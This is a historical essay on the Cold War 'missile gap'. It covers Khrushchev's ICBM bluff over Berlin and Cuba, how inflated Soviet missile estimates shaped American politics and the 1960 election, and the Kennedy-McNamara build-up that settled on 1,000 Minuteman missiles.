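In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept an end to their occupation of West Berlin. If they refused, he said, he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and let it control the routes to the city. West Berlin lay more than 150 km inside East Germany, and its Western garrison of about 11,000 troops could not have defended it. The city's main protection was the risk that an attack would start a general war, in which the United States might use nuclear weapons.

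To weaken that protection, Khrushchev only needed Americans to believe that defending Berlin could lead to the destruction of their own cities, not that he would win a nuclear war. The columnist Walter Lippmann, who interviewed him shortly before the ultimatum, thought Khrushchev saw a military stalemate with the United States but believed rockets had made American positions in Germany and Turkey indefensible.

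Khrushchev's threats against Europe were better founded than his ICBM claims, because the Soviet Union did have medium-range missiles. He said that a single bomb would be enough for Bonn and that Soviet missiles could wipe out Turkey in fifteen minutes. In a September 1961 estimate published by the Office of the Historian, American agencies judged that Soviet claims of greater striking power rested mainly on the medium-range missiles. The ICBM claims were meant to make Europeans wonder whether the United States would risk New York for Berlin.

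The missiles help explain why Khrushchev thought he could press the West, but they explain his aims less well. In *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)*, Zubok (1993) notes that some historians think Khrushchev mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, while others think he was repairing his authority at home or giving in to pressure from Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, called the Berlin crisis an exercise in "atomic diplomacy".

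The Soviet documents Zubok found support the German motives most strongly. Skilled workers were leaving East Germany through Berlin, and Soviet officials feared that the richer West Germany might absorb it. In October 1958 the Soviet ambassador in Bonn told Ulbricht that their joint task was to slow West German rearmament, and that a delay of two or three years would be a serious gain. Khrushchev would probably have had these worries without Sputnik, but the apparent shift in the military balance may have made him bolder about acting on them.

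Khrushchev got some of what he wanted from the first Berlin crisis. The Western powers agreed to a foreign ministers' conference in 1959, and Eisenhower invited him to the United States that September. But his May 1959 deadline passed without a treaty, and the Western troops stayed. After the loss of the U-2 and the collapse of the Paris summit in May 1960, he waited for a new American president.

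At the start of Kennedy's term in early 1961, Khrushchev boasted again, saying in a speech at Sverdlovsk that the Soviet Union had "the most powerful rocket weapons in the world" (quoted in Kempe's *Thinking Global*). Soviet rockets arguably did have the most thrust, but the country had only four operational ICBM launchers. When he met Kennedy in Vienna in June, Khrushchev renewed his demand for a German treaty, with a year-end deadline. Kennedy told congressional leaders afterwards that Khrushchev now thought there was a nuclear balance that kept the United States from using nuclear weapons in local conflicts.

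On 13 August 1961 East Germany began to close the border in Berlin, and then it built the Wall. The Wall stopped the flight of workers, which was a real gain for the Soviet bloc, but Khrushchev had demanded much more, and Western troops kept their half of the city and their access to it. Even this gain is hard to credit to the imaginary ICBMs, because the Wall stood on the Eastern side of the line and the Soviet troops around Berlin were enough to discourage anyone from knocking it down.

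### Gilpatric's speech

The bluff was seriously flawed because it gave anyone it frightened a reason to build more missiles. The United States could afford to build far more than the Soviet Union, and it speeded up its programmes partly in response. By the end of 1961 it had more than five times as many ICBM launchers.

By then American officials also knew roughly how small the Soviet force was. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he and McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap favoured America. McNamara's remark to reporters in February had embarrassed the White House, but the administration later let its officials say more, and the September estimate gave them stronger evidence.

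Gilpatric made the fullest statement on 21 October 1961, to businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia. According to Time's *Our Real Strength*, which printed long excerpts, he said the United States had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers able to reach the Soviet Union with refuelling, and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all kinds. He mainly claimed that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. He said an enemy who provoked their use would be committing "an act of self-destruction".

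He gave no figure for Soviet missiles, but the comparison made sense only if the Soviet force was small. His figure for heavy bombers was about 100 higher than Norris and Cochran's later count for the end of that year, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

The speech stated government policy. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric recalled that Bundy drafted parts of it, Secretary of State Dean Rusk made changes and Kennedy read it in advance. The administration wanted to convince Khrushchev that it would resist a threat to Berlin, and to persuade its European allies to strengthen their conventional forces. Gilpatric thought the speech made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier. According to another history excerpted by Weapons and Warfare, American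 officials also used pictures to brief the NATO allies, expecting Soviet spies to pass on the details.

Gilpatric gave his speech during a Soviet party congress at which Khrushchev was already quarrelling with the Chinese. Two days later Malinovsky told the delegates, "The threat does not frighten us!" The speech cannot have caused Khrushchev to drop his year-end deadline for a German treaty, because he had done so on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke. At most, the speech made it harder for Khrushchev to issue another ultimatum.

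### The link to Cuba

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Many historians see this partly as a response to the collapse of his bluff. After October 1961 he could no longer rely on the Americans not knowing how few ICBMs he had. He also could not catch up quickly. In October 1962 he had 20 operational ICBMs to Kennedy's 160, according to Weapons and Warfare, and the new R-16 still took several hours to prepare. Marshal Kirill Moskalenko warned during the crisis that "there won't even be a wet spot left of any of us" before the missile was ready to launch.

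Khrushchev did have plenty of shorter-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba. A Time cover story suggested that Moscow hoped to redress the balance this way, "quickly, on the cheap". The Soviet plan called for 24 launchers for medium-range missiles and 16 for a longer-range type. Added to 20 ICBMs, these would have tripled the number of land-based missiles that could hit the United States, to 60. The Americans would still have been far ahead, but the missiles in Cuba would have given them much less warning.

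According to a later estimate published by the State Department, the Soviet Union interrupted its ICBM deployment in the summer and autumn of 1962, mainly for technical reasons. The interruption came after the decision to send missiles to Cuba, so it can have influenced that decision only if Khrushchev foresaw it.

The main rival explanation is that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba. The United States had sponsored the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961, and he had reason to expect another attempt. His son-in-law, the newspaper editor Alexei Adzhubei, met Kennedy in January 1962 and reported in *Alexei Adzhubei's Account of His Visit to Washington to the Central Committee* (1962) that Kennedy had compared the Cuban revolution with the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Soviet troops had crushed the uprising, so the comparison could easily sound like a threat. The weakness of this explanation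 is that Khrushchev could have tried to deter an invasion with Soviet troops and short-range weapons. Missiles that could hit Washington were more provocative, though he may have thought them more convincing.

Another theory is that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in response to the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which he resented and wanted to answer in kind. According to Commentary's *The Missiles of October*, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately assured the Soviet ambassador during the settlement that the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy would soon be gone. This shows that Khrushchev valued their removal in October, but not that he had sent missiles to Cuba to trade them for the Jupiters.

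Others think he was aiming at Berlin, where he still wanted a treaty and could have pressed for one from a stronger position. Gilpatric leaned this way, telling WGBH that he had seen the missiles as a tactical step that would greatly complicate American policy in NATO and over Berlin, rather than as a major strategic move. This explanation overlaps with the one about the missile balance, because Khrushchev would have been trying to regain the leverage his ICBM claims had once given him.

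*Khrushchev's Cold War* (2006), by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, draws on notes from the Presidium, the party's ruling body. In January 1962 Khrushchev told his colleagues that he wanted to keep up the pressure on the West while stopping just short of war, comparing this to filling a glass until the liquid bulges above the rim. On 21 May he presented the plan to put missiles in Cuba as a way to help Cuba survive, but he also called it "an offensive policy". His memoirs, which *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes as self-serving, likewise put the defence of Cuba first and add that the missiles would have evened the balance of power.

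He probably had both aims. Gilpatric's speech is less clearly a cause than the missile imbalance itself, because seven months passed between the speech and the decision, and Khrushchev would have been behind without it. But while the Americans believed in his ICBMs, he had less need to send real missiles to Cuba.

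## How the missile gap spread through American politics

Khrushchev seldom said how many missiles he had, so Americans came up with their own figures. Most of these figures came from secret estimates and reached the public through leaks, newspaper columns and Senate hearings. By October 1960, when John F. Kennedy was telling voters that the Soviet Union would soon have more missiles than the United States, the figures had lost most of the estimators' caveats.

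### The bomber gap

Americans had a similar scare over Soviet bombers a few years earlier. In February 1954 the magazine Aviation Week described new Soviet bombers that could reach the United States, and Congress was soon debating them. That April, American attachés at a rehearsal for the May Day air show saw between 12 and 20 Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts inferred that the Soviet Union had built 25 to 40. After the 1955 Moscow air show, they quickly raised their forecasts. According to Kaplan in Bird and Bird, the Air Force at one point predicted 600 to 800 Bisons.

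The agencies' positions on Soviet bomber strength matched their budget interests. The Air Force could justify a large bomber fleet by pointing to forecasts of a large Soviet one, while Army intelligence sided with the CIA economists who disputed those forecasts. CIA director Allen Dulles hesitated to accept his economists' findings, partly because the agency had supported the higher figures for years.

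In classified documents, the agencies switched from forecasting bombers to forecasting missiles, and according to Kaplan nobody in the Senate knew where the missile forecast had come from. Eisenhower knew, and in 1958 he asked his aide Andrew Goodpaster to find out why the Soviet bombers forecast earlier had never appeared. Goodpaster reviewed the old estimates and reported that they had relied on false assumptions. Eisenhower therefore had good reason to doubt the missile gap, but he could not explain why without revealing the estimates.

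### From 500 missiles to 2,000

The leak of the Gaither Report in late 1957 helped Eisenhower's critics because he had appointed the panel. One newspaper story, cited in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, was headlined "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival". Eisenhower kept the report secret, and Symington led the calls to release it. Readers learned the panel's conclusions but not how little it knew about Soviet missiles. *Presidential Elections* (2016), a study of intelligence issues in American campaigns, notes that the panel had no access to the U-2 photographs.

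The columnist Joseph Alsop, a friend of Kennedy's, published some of the most alarming numbers. In the summer of 1958 he predicted that the Soviets would have 1,000 ICBMs in 1961 and 2,000 in 1963. In October 1959, citing classified intelligence, he put the 1963 figure at up to 1,500.

| Date | Document or speaker | Soviet ICBMs | American ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Secret national estimate | 500 at some point between 1960 and 1962 | No figure |
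| Summer 1958 | Alsop | 1,000 in 1961; 2,000 in 1963 | 60 in 1961; 130 in 1963 |
| Early 1959 | Neil McElroy, secretary of defense, to Congress | Possibly three times the American number | No figure |
| October 1959 | Alsop | Up to 1,500 by 1963 | 130 by 1963 |
| February 1960 | Secret national estimate | 350–450 in mid-1963; 640 according to the Air Force | No figure |
| October 1960 | Kennedy, in a televised debate | "Outnumbering us" by 1961, 1962 or 1963 | No figure |
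| Later counts | | 4 in mid-1961; 91 in mid-1963 | 57 at the end of 1961; 160 in October 1962 |

Alsop's American figure for 1961 was about right. The United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles that year and ended the year with 57 ICBM launchers. His Soviet figure for 1961 was twice the official forecast. Some intelligence officers at SAC thought the Soviet Union might have up to 1,000 missiles by 1961 or 1962. Alsop may have heard the number from them, though the match could be a coincidence.

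Alsop was also comparing American plans with guesses about Soviet capacity. The Arms Control Association calls this an "apples and oranges" comparison and thinks it explains most of the misperception.

Kennedy took up the issue in the Senate on 14 August 1958, while running for re-election. He accused the administration of putting "fiscal security ahead of national security" and said the country could afford to "close the missile gap", which is the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the phrase. His best-known later statements give no count of Soviet missiles, which was prudent but also left his opponents with little to refute. In a remark quoted in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, he explained that he wanted to avoid "conflicting claims and confusions over dates and numbers".

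### Symington's sources

Symington had been secretary of the Air Force under President Truman and hoped to win the 1960 Democratic nomination. Thomas Lanphier, a Convair executive, had been his assistant at the Air Force and later led the Air Force Association. Lanphier thought the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington took this claim to Dulles in August 1958 and brought Lanphier with him. The committee that checked it suggested that Lanphier's Air Force sources might have also counted shorter-range missiles.

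Symington was not satisfied, and on 29 August he gave Eisenhower a letter (*Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*) in which he wrote that Dulles appeared to have "heavily underrated" Soviet missile development. At their meeting, Symington argued that the count of Soviet tests was too low to fit the forecast of Soviet missiles, according to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. Eisenhower suggested that he raise this with McElroy and the top intelligence officials.

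Symington was right about the inconsistency, but over the following months Dulles and his staff realized that the mistake was in the forecast. Eisenhower told Symington that his Air Force sources could not know everything senior officials knew. He did not mention the U-2 or the radar in Turkey, so Symington had little reason to change his mind.

### What each side stood to gain

A high estimate of Soviet missile numbers helped the Air Force because more Soviet missiles meant more targets for Strategic Air Command (SAC) to hit. SAC would also lose more bombers and missiles in a surprise attack, so it would need spares. Convair could expect to build some of the additional American missiles.

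The Army and Navy had the opposite interest, since money the Air Force did not spend on ICBMs might go to them. Their estimates turned out to be the closest, but few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took them seriously, partly because of this interest. The Navy had also hurt its credibility. By Kaplan's account, its intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

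The missile gap gave the Democrats a way to attack Eisenhower, a popular former general, on defence. According to *Presidential Elections*, Kennedy's advisers thought he would beat Richard Nixon on domestic issues if he could neutralize Nixon's reputation in foreign affairs. The gap also fit Kennedy's broader message that the country had stagnated in the 1950s.

Alsop had pushed the missile gap hard, and he presumably gained influence by printing secret figures that his readers could not check. But he was at least willing to print lower figures when his sources gave him them. On 25 September 1961, four days after the new estimate, he reported that the maximum for the current Soviet force had fallen from about 200 ICBMs to "well under 50". Even the old maximum was only a fifth of what he had once predicted for 1961.

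### Why Eisenhower's denials failed

Eisenhower's best evidence against a missile gap came from the secret U-2 flights. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, recommended disclosing it, but Eisenhower thought the diplomatic damage and the loss of intelligence would be too great. After the flights became public in May 1960, Nixon wanted him to release what they had found, but Eisenhower still refused. He feared that exposing Khrushchev's boasts as false would push Khrushchev into actually building the missiles.

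*Presidential Elections* suggests that the U-2 photographs would have disproved the missile gap, but this is doubtful because the planes had missed so much territory. In August 1960 Allen Dulles himself expected the Soviets to have 150 launchers by mid-1961, more than twice as many as the United States planned to have that year. Critics could have quoted that forecast against Eisenhower if he had published everything.

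The administration also kept changing its answer. Licklider's *The Missile Gap Controversy* (1970) found that administration spokesmen generally conceded a missile gap but denied a "deterrence gap". They meant that the Soviet Union might have more ICBMs but could not destroy all the American bombers and missiles in one attack. McElroy's testimony in early 1959 about a three-to-one Soviet lead fitted this position. Eisenhower and Nixon also said that Truman had created any gap and that they had closed it.

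In January 1960 McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap. He explained that the new figures described what the Soviet Union probably would build, rather than what it could build, as earlier figures had. Symington replied that officials had "juggled" the intelligence books to balance the budget.

At a secret Senate hearing on 29 January, Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles answered repeatedly that the change reflected more evidence about the Soviet programme as well as a change in method. He would not say much about failed Soviet launches, and when Symington asked whether he did not know or did not want to tell them, Dulles said that his sources were highly sensitive. The senators' lawyer kept questioning him until after half past five, and Dulles left angry.

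The charge of juggling was probably false, because the CIA's missile experts had abandoned the idea of a crash programme months earlier. But the critics were right to be wary of the new method, because the agencies knew even less about Soviet intentions than about Soviet factories. Gates had also overstated his case, since the estimate behind his testimony forecast 140 to 200 Soviet launchers in mid-1961, at least twice as many as the United States planned to have.

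Some of Eisenhower's own officers contradicted him. That same month, General Power gave his speech about the 300 missiles that could cripple SAC, and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed the Air Force's more pessimistic view. Somebody also leaked the Air Force's dissent. The Washington Post reported in January that the Soviet Union could have more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1963, above even the Air Force's figure of 640.

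### What Dulles told Kennedy

Historians have long argued about whether Kennedy knew during the 1960 campaign that there was no missile gap. The fullest account is the National Security Archive's *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*, a chapter from a CIA history of briefings for presidential candidates.

Dulles briefed Kennedy alone for more than two hours on 23 July 1960, at Kennedy's holiday home in Hyannis Port, Massachusetts. They discussed Soviet missiles and bombers, along with Berlin, Cuba and the Congo. Day's *Of myths and missiles* quotes Dulles's letter to Eisenhower about the meeting. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that the Defense Department was "the competent authority on this question". He often gave Congress the same answer.

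Dulles then urged the White House to let Gates brief Kennedy. It refused at first but agreed by the end of August. *Presidential Elections* says the briefing took place, but the CIA history mentions only the approval. Neither describes what Gates said.

Kennedy and Dulles met once more before the election, for about half an hour on 19 September. In his notes, Dulles mentioned the Soviet space programme but not the number of ICBMs. Kennedy also asked what would replace the U-2. Dulles told him only that work on new aircraft and satellites was going reasonably well, although the Corona satellite programme had returned its first film the month before. On 2 November General Cabell brought Kennedy a memorandum, but it was about possible crises around the world.

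Kennedy knew some of the intelligence before he became president, as Day argues, but there is no good evidence that Dulles told him there was no gap. Dulles kept closely to the national estimates, and no estimate from 1960 contained that conclusion. One from February included a warning that 1961 could give the Soviet Union "its most favorable opportunity to gain a decided military, political, and psychological advantage".

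It is less clear whether Kennedy learned how much the agencies disagreed. *Presidential Elections* says that Dulles described the competing views and said that no launch sites had been confirmed outside the test ranges. But it takes the details from an estimate dated 1 August, nine days after the long briefing. If Kennedy heard that the Army and Navy now expected only 50 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, he probably heard it after that briefing.

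### Whether the critics were sincere

Most of the critics probably believed in the missile gap. Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who often went with Dulles to brief Congress, recalled that the agencies' findings were "sufficiently scary" to support people who wanted a new administration. Kennedy was a member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which received much of this material. Gerald Ford, then a Republican congressman, remembered Dulles and his colleagues painting "the most scary picture possible" of Soviet power, though he said he had not believed it.

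Symington also behaved as if he believed his claims. He took them privately to Dulles and Eisenhower and gave intelligence officials a chance to check them. A politician who knew his evidence was false would have had little reason to do that.

Kennedy said that in an uncertain age he wanted the country to "err on the side of security". That was a good reason to take precautions, since the United States could have lost far more by underestimating the Soviet force than by overestimating it. It gave him less reason to tell television viewers, as he did that October, that the Soviet Union was "going to be ahead of us".

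Day suggests comparing Kennedy's speeches from before and after the July briefing. In February 1960 Kennedy told the Senate that the country faced "a gap on which we are gambling with our survival". On 15 October he said the danger would come between 1962 and 1964. On 18 October he told the American Legion, a veterans' organization, that Soviet missiles endangered the country's ability to retaliate, "and thus our survival itself". Kennedy does not appear to have softened his claims in these few speeches, but the briefing had given him little reason to.

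Kennedy's reaction to the truth is further evidence that he had not known it. During the transition, the scientist Jerome Wiesner reportedly told him that the gap was a fiction, and Kennedy swore. In February 1961 he read in the New York Times that his administration's study had found no evidence of a gap. According to Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, he phoned McNamara and said, "What the hell is this?" By then he may have been angry mainly about the politics. The Republican National Committee soon called the missile gap the "grand deception" of the campaign.

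*Presidential Elections* makes the more serious accusation that everyone in the administration could see by March 1961 that there was no gap, and that Kennedy let the public keep believing in one to win support for larger defence budgets. The first claim is too strong. According to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, McNamara had told reporters that the Soviet Union probably had no more ICBMs than the United States, but he had not denied that it might move ahead within three years. As late as June, the official estimate allowed for up to 100 Soviet launchers.

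Kennedy later joked in a taped conversation with McNamara that he was one of those who had spread the myth of the missile gap, "a patriotic and misguided man". In 1963 he asked his national security adviser for a study of how the myth had started.

### How much it mattered in the election

Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, credits Kennedy's victory largely to his use of the missile gap. This is difficult to prove because Kennedy won the popular vote by about 0.2 percentage points, so almost anything that helped him could have been decisive, including his religion, his debate performance or the state of the economy.

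The polls are only indirect evidence. Among people who watched the debates, 62% agreed with Kennedy that American prestige was falling, but prestige covered far more than missiles. Kennedy and Nixon were nearly level in early October, and Kennedy led by six points at the end of the month. *Presidential Elections* treats this as a sign that his arguments were working. But in those weeks he was also debating Nixon about Cuba and two small islands off China, and most of his lead had disappeared by election day. The gap had not been a major issue in the 1958 midterm elections, when the official missile forecasts were near their highest.

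The issue probably helped Kennedy most by supporting his larger claim that the country was falling behind. In one debate he recalled Nixon telling Khrushchev that the Soviet Union might be ahead in rocket thrust but the United States was ahead in colour television. Kennedy said he thought rocket thrust was more important. He was right that Soviet rockets were more powerful, and in the same answer he predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have more missiles. Nixon had to defend a missile policy he had done little to shape, without the intelligence that Eisenhower refused to release.

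## What the United States built in response, and whether it overreacted

Kennedy took office promising to close the missile gap, but most of the missiles needed to do so were already in production or development, and several of the programmes were older than Sputnik. Overreaction here means a response larger or riskier than the same decision-makers would have chosen if they had known the facts. Programmes that would have gone ahead anyway don't count, except where fear of Soviet missiles made them bigger.

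### Programmes older than Sputnik

In October 1957 the Air Force was developing two ICBMs, Atlas and Titan, and a shorter-range missile called Thor. The Army was developing Jupiter, a rival to Thor, and the Navy was working on Polaris for its submarines. *Eisenhower for Our Time* puts American missile spending at $3 million in 1953 and $1.4 billion in 1957. Von Braun blamed the American lag on the years from 1945 to 1951, when the country had almost no ballistic missile programme.

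The Air Force had hedged against the failure of its Atlas missile by developing a second one, Titan. Air Force/Space Digest (1964) traces Titan to the reports of an advisory committee under the mathematician John von Neumann, beginning in 1954. Atlas was expected to be ready sooner, but supporters of a two-stage rocket like Titan thought relying on Atlas alone was too risky. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* calls the Air Force's ICBM effort a crash programme, and American intelligence wrongly feared that the Soviet Union had one too.

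### What Eisenhower added

After Sputnik, Eisenhower spent more on defence, but much less than his critics wanted. The measures that the Gaither panel valued most would have cost almost $4 billion a year. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, the satellite, the panel's report and the Democrats' claims together added about $2 billion to the defence budget, or roughly 5%. Eisenhower told his advisers that he did not want to spend money in response to public pressure, but some of the $2 billion was spent for that reason.

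He had a good technical reason to wait. Crews had to fuel the early missiles just before launch, and the Air Force was already working on Minuteman, a solid-fuel ICBM that could sit ready in a silo. The Air Force's own *ICBM Force Objectives* (February 1958) described Atlas and Titan as expensive and complex, and the service expected to start replacing them in 1963.

The government expanded its missile plans anyway. When the Gaither panel reported, the government planned an initial force of 80 Atlas and Titan missiles. By September 1961 it planned to have 249 in mid-1964. Eisenhower was probably responsible for most of this growth, because Kennedy had cut two Titan squadrons in the meantime. The Air Force had retired every Atlas and the first version of Titan by 1965, so many of these missiles served for only two or three years.

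Polaris was a better investment. The Navy had planned to send it to sea in 1963 and managed to do so in November 1960.

Thor and Jupiter missiles could reach the Soviet Union only from bases abroad. Eisenhower had agreed to offer Thors to Britain in March 1957, before Sputnik, but he offered Jupiters to other allies after the launch, partly to reassure them. Britain received 60 Thors, Italy 30 Jupiters and Turkey 15, for a total of 105, fewer than half the 240 such missiles the Gaither panel had wanted.

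Most of the new institutions were for research and education. In 1958 the government created ARPA, a Pentagon agency for advanced research, and NASA, the civilian space agency. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, funding for the National Science Foundation tripled in a year, to $134 million for 1959. NASA's budget eventually rose to nearly 5% of federal spending, but mostly because Kennedy decided in 1961 to send astronauts to the moon.

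The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 provided roughly $1 billion over four years, including student loans and money for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. Sputnik was only part of the reason. Marion Folsom, the secretary of health, education and welfare, recalled that he and Eisenhower had turned to science teaching before the launch, because Congress was unlikely to pass their earlier plan to build classrooms. Sputnik gave the new plan momentum, and Eisenhower then tried mainly to keep Congress from going further.

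### What Kennedy added

On 28 March 1961, seven weeks after McNamara told reporters that there was no missile gap, Kennedy asked Congress for changes to the strategic forces. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *March 28, 1961* lists them. He wanted half of SAC's bombers on ground alert, and he replaced three planned squadrons of mobile Minutemen with three in silos. He also cut back Titan and limited the B-70, a planned supersonic bomber, to research. Putting more bombers on alert made sense whether the Soviet Union had a few missiles or hundreds.

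The decisions of that autumn are harder to defend. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara proposed increasing the number of US ICBMs and Polaris missiles from 122 in mid-1961 to 1,887 by mid-1967. He estimated that all long-range nuclear forces, including bombers, would cost $31.3 billion over five years. The White House received the draft shortly after 23 September, within days of the new intelligence estimate.

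McNamara did not claim that there was a missile gap. He told Kennedy that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 ICBM launchers, which was above the agencies' new figure of 10 to 25 but far below the number he planned for the United States. He expected the Soviet Union to have 200 to 400 ICBMs in mid-1964, when the United States would have about 850. Only the most pessimistic forecast from the Air Force, the service that had been most wrong, gave the Soviet Union as many as 850. McNamara's plan may have matched that forecast partly by accident, since earlier decisions had already funded 600 Minutemen.

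He also rejected building enough missiles to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. He thought the Soviets could cheaply defeat such an attempt by hiding or protecting their missiles, and that the buildup risked provoking an arms race.

### How the Minuteman force came to be 1,000

The Air Force wanted many more Minuteman missiles than the administration ordered. In an interview published as WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled visiting a California missile base with Kennedy in 1962. SAC's commander began a sentence with "when we get the 10,000 Minutemen", and the startled president asked McNamara whether they were ordering that many. McNamara said they were ordering 1,000. The head of the Air Force had already cut the request to 3,000, and the Air Force formally proposed 2,600 by mid-1967 in September 1961.

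McNamara's staff had calculated how much American forces could destroy after a Soviet attack. The larger forces proposed by the Air Force and Navy would cost almost $10 billion more over five years than the smaller plan. In the middle case for 1967, American forces would destroy 79% of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities under either plan. The larger forces would destroy 25% of the protected Soviet missile sites instead of 7%, which was still far too few to prevent retaliation.

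This was a good argument against 2,600 Minutemen, but it did not establish that the country needed 1,000. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that he had first tried to keep to Eisenhower's plan. When nobody took that seriously, he argued for 200. He and Carl Kaysen of the National Security Council staff then argued for 400. By Wiesner's account, McNamara said that 1,000 was the smallest number he could request without serious political trouble after a campaign fought on the missile gap.

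McNamara gave a different reason. He told WGBH that new missiles took five to seven years to design, build and deploy, so he had to guess how many the Soviet Union would have by then. He planned for what he called the "most probable worst case" and suspected that Kaysen had planned for the most probable case. But he also remembered constant pressure from Congress to buy more missiles.

The documents favour Wiesner's explanation, though they do not rule out McNamara's. An internal comment from 1963, published by the Office of the Historian, compared three years of McNamara's plans. In 1961 he justified his missiles mainly by the need to hit Soviet forces. In 1962 he stressed limiting damage to the United States, and in 1963 he relied on "assured destruction", the ability to devastate Soviet society after absorbing an attack. Over that period the list of urgent Soviet targets shrank from 1,225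 to 750, while the planned number of American missiles hardly changed. The writer thought the missile figure might be the lowest that the armed services would accept.

The same comment questioned McNamara's worst case, which combined six pieces of bad luck. If each had a one-in-two chance and they were independent, all six would occur together only once in 64 times. Assuming independence makes the worst case look too unlikely, because a determined Soviet effort could have made several of them happen at once. But one in two is a high estimate for each.

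In December 1963, Kermit Gordon, the budget director, used McNamara's own figures to argue for a slower build-up. McNamara's test was whether American forces could retaliate by killing 30% of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. The results in the table, which is from *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, include the damage done by bombers and Polaris.

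| Minutemen in mid-1969 | Population killed, expected case | Industry destroyed, expected case | Population killed, pessimistic case | Industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |
| 1,400 | 72% | 90% | 33% | 54% |

In the expected case, the United States could pass the test without any Minuteman missiles. In the pessimistic case, 1,000 was the smallest number in the table that passed. McNamara had chosen a number close to 1,000 two years before he adopted the test, so the test doesn't explain his original choice.

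He also changed his target several times, although he later remembered holding to exactly 1,000 all along. His 1961 plan called for 1,100 silo missiles by 1969, and he then aimed for 1,300 and 1,200 before settling on 1,000. According to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*, all 1,000 were on alert by the end of 1967.

By 1967 the American force was much larger than deterrence required. McNamara (1967) said in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* that 400 weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. He told WGBH that he had deliberately exaggerated how much damage the Soviet Union could tolerate, to be sure of deterring it.

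### Whether the American build-up caused the Soviet one

The Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963. When the two countries agreed to freeze their launcher numbers in 1972, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 finished or under construction, and the United States had 1,054. If the American build-up caused this Soviet growth, believing in the missile gap was a serious mistake, because it helped create the threat that Americans had imagined.

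There is some evidence that it did. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* attributes the agencies' low forecasts in the 1960s to their failure to see what Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. Wiesner had already argued in 1961 that the Russians would probably match any level the United States chose, so Americans should decide how many missiles they wanted the Russians to have. The National Security Archive (2021) likewise concludes that neither superpower was willing to be inferior and that both sought an advantage.

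The timing also fits. Soviet engineers began developing the SS-11, a light ICBM suited to large-scale deployment, in 1963, after Kennedy's expansion and the humiliation in Cuba. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara raised his forecast of Soviet launchers for 1968 from 514–582 to 600–700 and attributed the whole increase to SS-11s.

McNamara's 1967 remark about a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon", which people often cite, is weak evidence about why the Soviet Union responded to Minuteman as it did. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) shows him predicting that a large American missile defence, which the United States had not built, would lead the Soviet Union to build more missiles.

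Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, dispute the idea that American buildups drove Soviet ones. They cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which found that the Soviet Union responded to improvements in American technology but built so many weapons mainly because its arms industry needed steady production. They also quote Secretary of Defense Harold Brown, who said of the Soviets in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

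Their study defends American nuclear modernization and deals mostly with decisions from the late 1960s on, so it does not settle what happened in 1961. The first half of Brown's remark is also what we would expect if the Soviets were reacting. The study's most useful source is an official Pentagon history of the arms competition, which found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected both simple reaction and a fixed Soviet plan as explanations.

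The better evidence against the claim is that the Soviet build-up had several causes that predated Kennedy or had little to do with him. The Soviet Union was already preparing to deploy the R-16 when he took office. A 1960 American estimate, reprinted by the CIA, predicted that the Soviets would escape "strategic inequality" mainly by building ICBMs. The agency's history also stresses Khrushchev's fall in 1964, because he had paid for missiles by cutting conventional forces, while his successors expanded both. The Soviet Union also kept building after the United States stopped at 1,054 ICBMs, which a desire to match the American force cannot fully explain.

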